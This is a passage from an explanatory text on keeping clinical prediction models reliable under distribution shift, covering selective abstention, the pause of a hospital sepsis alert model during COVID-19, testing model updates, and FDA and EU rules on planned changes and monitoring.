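Bansak and colleagues compared these three approaches on Dutch data. The early outcome was the share of time worked in the first year, and the final outcome was the share over two years. The combined approach had a mean squared error 20% to 25% lower than either of the others. Under their random-shift model, the combined approach does better than using the older group alone because the early outcome explains part of the variation in the final one. In the invented example, the unexplained variance falls from 0.20 to 0.13, which reduces the expected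 error from the shift between the older and recent groups by more than a third. The later shift between the recent group and the new arrivals affects all three approaches equally.

An early outcome that only weakly predicts the final one does little harm, because the combined forecast then stays close to the one from the older group. A temporary disruption can do more harm, because if a pandemic affected only the recent group and conditions have since returned to normal, the older data alone may give a better forecast. The approach can also fail if the link between early and final outcomes changes, for example because more first-year jobs are temporary.

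### Abstaining on some cases

A hospital can also limit a model to the cases it handles well and send the rest to staff. A selective classifier does this by making a prediction only when its confidence score exceeds a threshold. Its coverage is the share of cases it makes predictions for. If every correct prediction scored higher than every wrong one, a model that is right 80% of the time could cover 80% of cases without error, or 90% of cases with an accuracy of 0.80 / 0.90, or about 89%.

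In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) analyze why real models fall short of this ideal. One reason is that their scores rank some wrong predictions above right ones. Recalibration barely helps, because a curve that preserves the order of the scores leaves the same cases at the top. Temperature scaling, the most common method for networks with several classes, can change the order slightly. In tests on image classifiers, it made the probabilities more accurate but hardly improved the choice of which cases to reject. Averaging five separately trained networks improved that choice the most.

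Whether abstention helps after a shift depends on which cases the shift affects. At hospital B, A's rule is least confident about frequently admitted patients, who are also the only ones the home visits affect. If staff decide those cases themselves, the rule's error rate on the other 90% of patients is 15%, the same as at A.

The result is worse in the two-feature example. The model is 96% confident when the features agree and 75% confident when they disagree, so the operator has it abstain when they disagree. In training, the model then covers 70% of cases and is 96% accurate on them. In deployment, it covers only 35% of cases and is 43% accurate on them, so staff have to handle 65% of cases instead of 30%.

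Rabanser and Papernot similarly found, in experiments with distorted images and with tissue slides from a different hospital, that accuracy on the accepted cases fell further below the ideal as the shift grew stronger. A confidence score comes from the same training data as the predictions, so the shift that makes abstention necessary can also make the score unreliable. It is safer to add rules based on outside knowledge, such as not using a model trained on adults for children, and to keep checking outcomes for a random sample of the accepted cases.

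### How a hospital suspended its sepsis model

In the spring of 2020, nurses at the University of Michigan's hospital reported that Epic's sepsis model was producing too many alerts. The hospital paused the alerts in April, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. According to Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee responsible for the decision, the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. This resembles the earlier flu clinic example, in which a new virus made fever a weaker sign of flu.

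In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) later counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. The table combines data from all 24 hospitals, with weeks measured from each hospital's first COVID-19 case.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
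| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |

Part of the increase came from having fewer patients, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations. But even if the hospitals had lost only patients without alerts, the share would have risen to just 14.4% (953 / 6,634). The rest of the rise, to 20.5%, came from 410 more alerts per day.

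These figures do not show that the model had become less accurate, because Wong and colleagues did not measure its accuracy. The remaining patients were sicker on average, so more of them may have needed attention. Suspending the model was still reasonable, because hospitals had built their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections, and even correct alerts take up nurses' time when they have little to spare.

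The hospital learned of the problem from the nurses' reports before anyone had measured the model's accuracy. Finlayson and colleagues recommend making such reports easy and telling staff what came of them. An automatic check on the share of patients with an alert would also have helped, since it doesn't require data on patient outcomes. Someone must have the authority to act on these signals, and staff need a procedure that works without the model.

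### Checking a new version before it replaces the old

The new version may fix one problem and cause another, so the operator should test it on recent cases that the engineers did not use to build it. Running it silently, with its predictions on live cases hidden from staff, also tests the data supply. Finlayson and colleagues recommend silent running when a hospital introduces a model in a new setting, and it suits updates just as well.

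Both versions should score the same cases because, as shown earlier, this requires fewer cases than testing each version on its own sample. At hospital B, about 500 recent patients would usually be enough to confirm a four-point improvement.

Before the test, the operator should set the smallest improvement that justifies a replacement and the largest loss allowed in any important group. If the old model has influenced treatment, the operator also needs to account for its effects on the recorded outcomes, as discussed earlier. If the new version passes, the operator can introduce it at one site first and keep the old version ready in case of problems. Keeping the old version is particularly useful when the shift is temporary, because it may perform better again once the shift ends.

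### Rules on planned changes and monitoring

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical devices get approval for some future updates in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan contain three parts:

- a description of the planned changes
- the methods for developing, validating and introducing them
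- an assessment of their effects

The FDA reviews the manufacturer's plan for changes as part of the application to market the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each. The December 2024 version of the FDA's guidance divided the methods for making these changes into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures.

Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that updates may be automatic or manual and may apply everywhere or only at certain sites. Changes outside the manufacturer's plan may still require a new submission. For example, a manufacturer could not extend a model to children under a plan that covers only quarterly retraining for adults. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the guidance is not binding, and the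 exemption for approved devices applies only if the device remains safe and effective after the change.

The FDA also published draft guidance in January 2025 on managing AI devices throughout their use. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalizing it was among the agency's top priorities for the next twelve months.

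The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places more explicit duties on both providers and users. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to have a monitoring plan and to collect and analyze performance data throughout a system's lifetime. Under Article 26, organizations that use such a system must monitor it too. If they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Article 43 resembles the American approach to planned updates. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider specified in the original assessment do not require a new one.

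The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties, and August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so providers need to check which dates are in force. Makers of medical devices already have similar duties under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021. Article 83 of that regulation requires them to gather and analyze data on a device's quality, performance and safety throughout its lifetime, and to use the results to decide on any preventive or corrective action.
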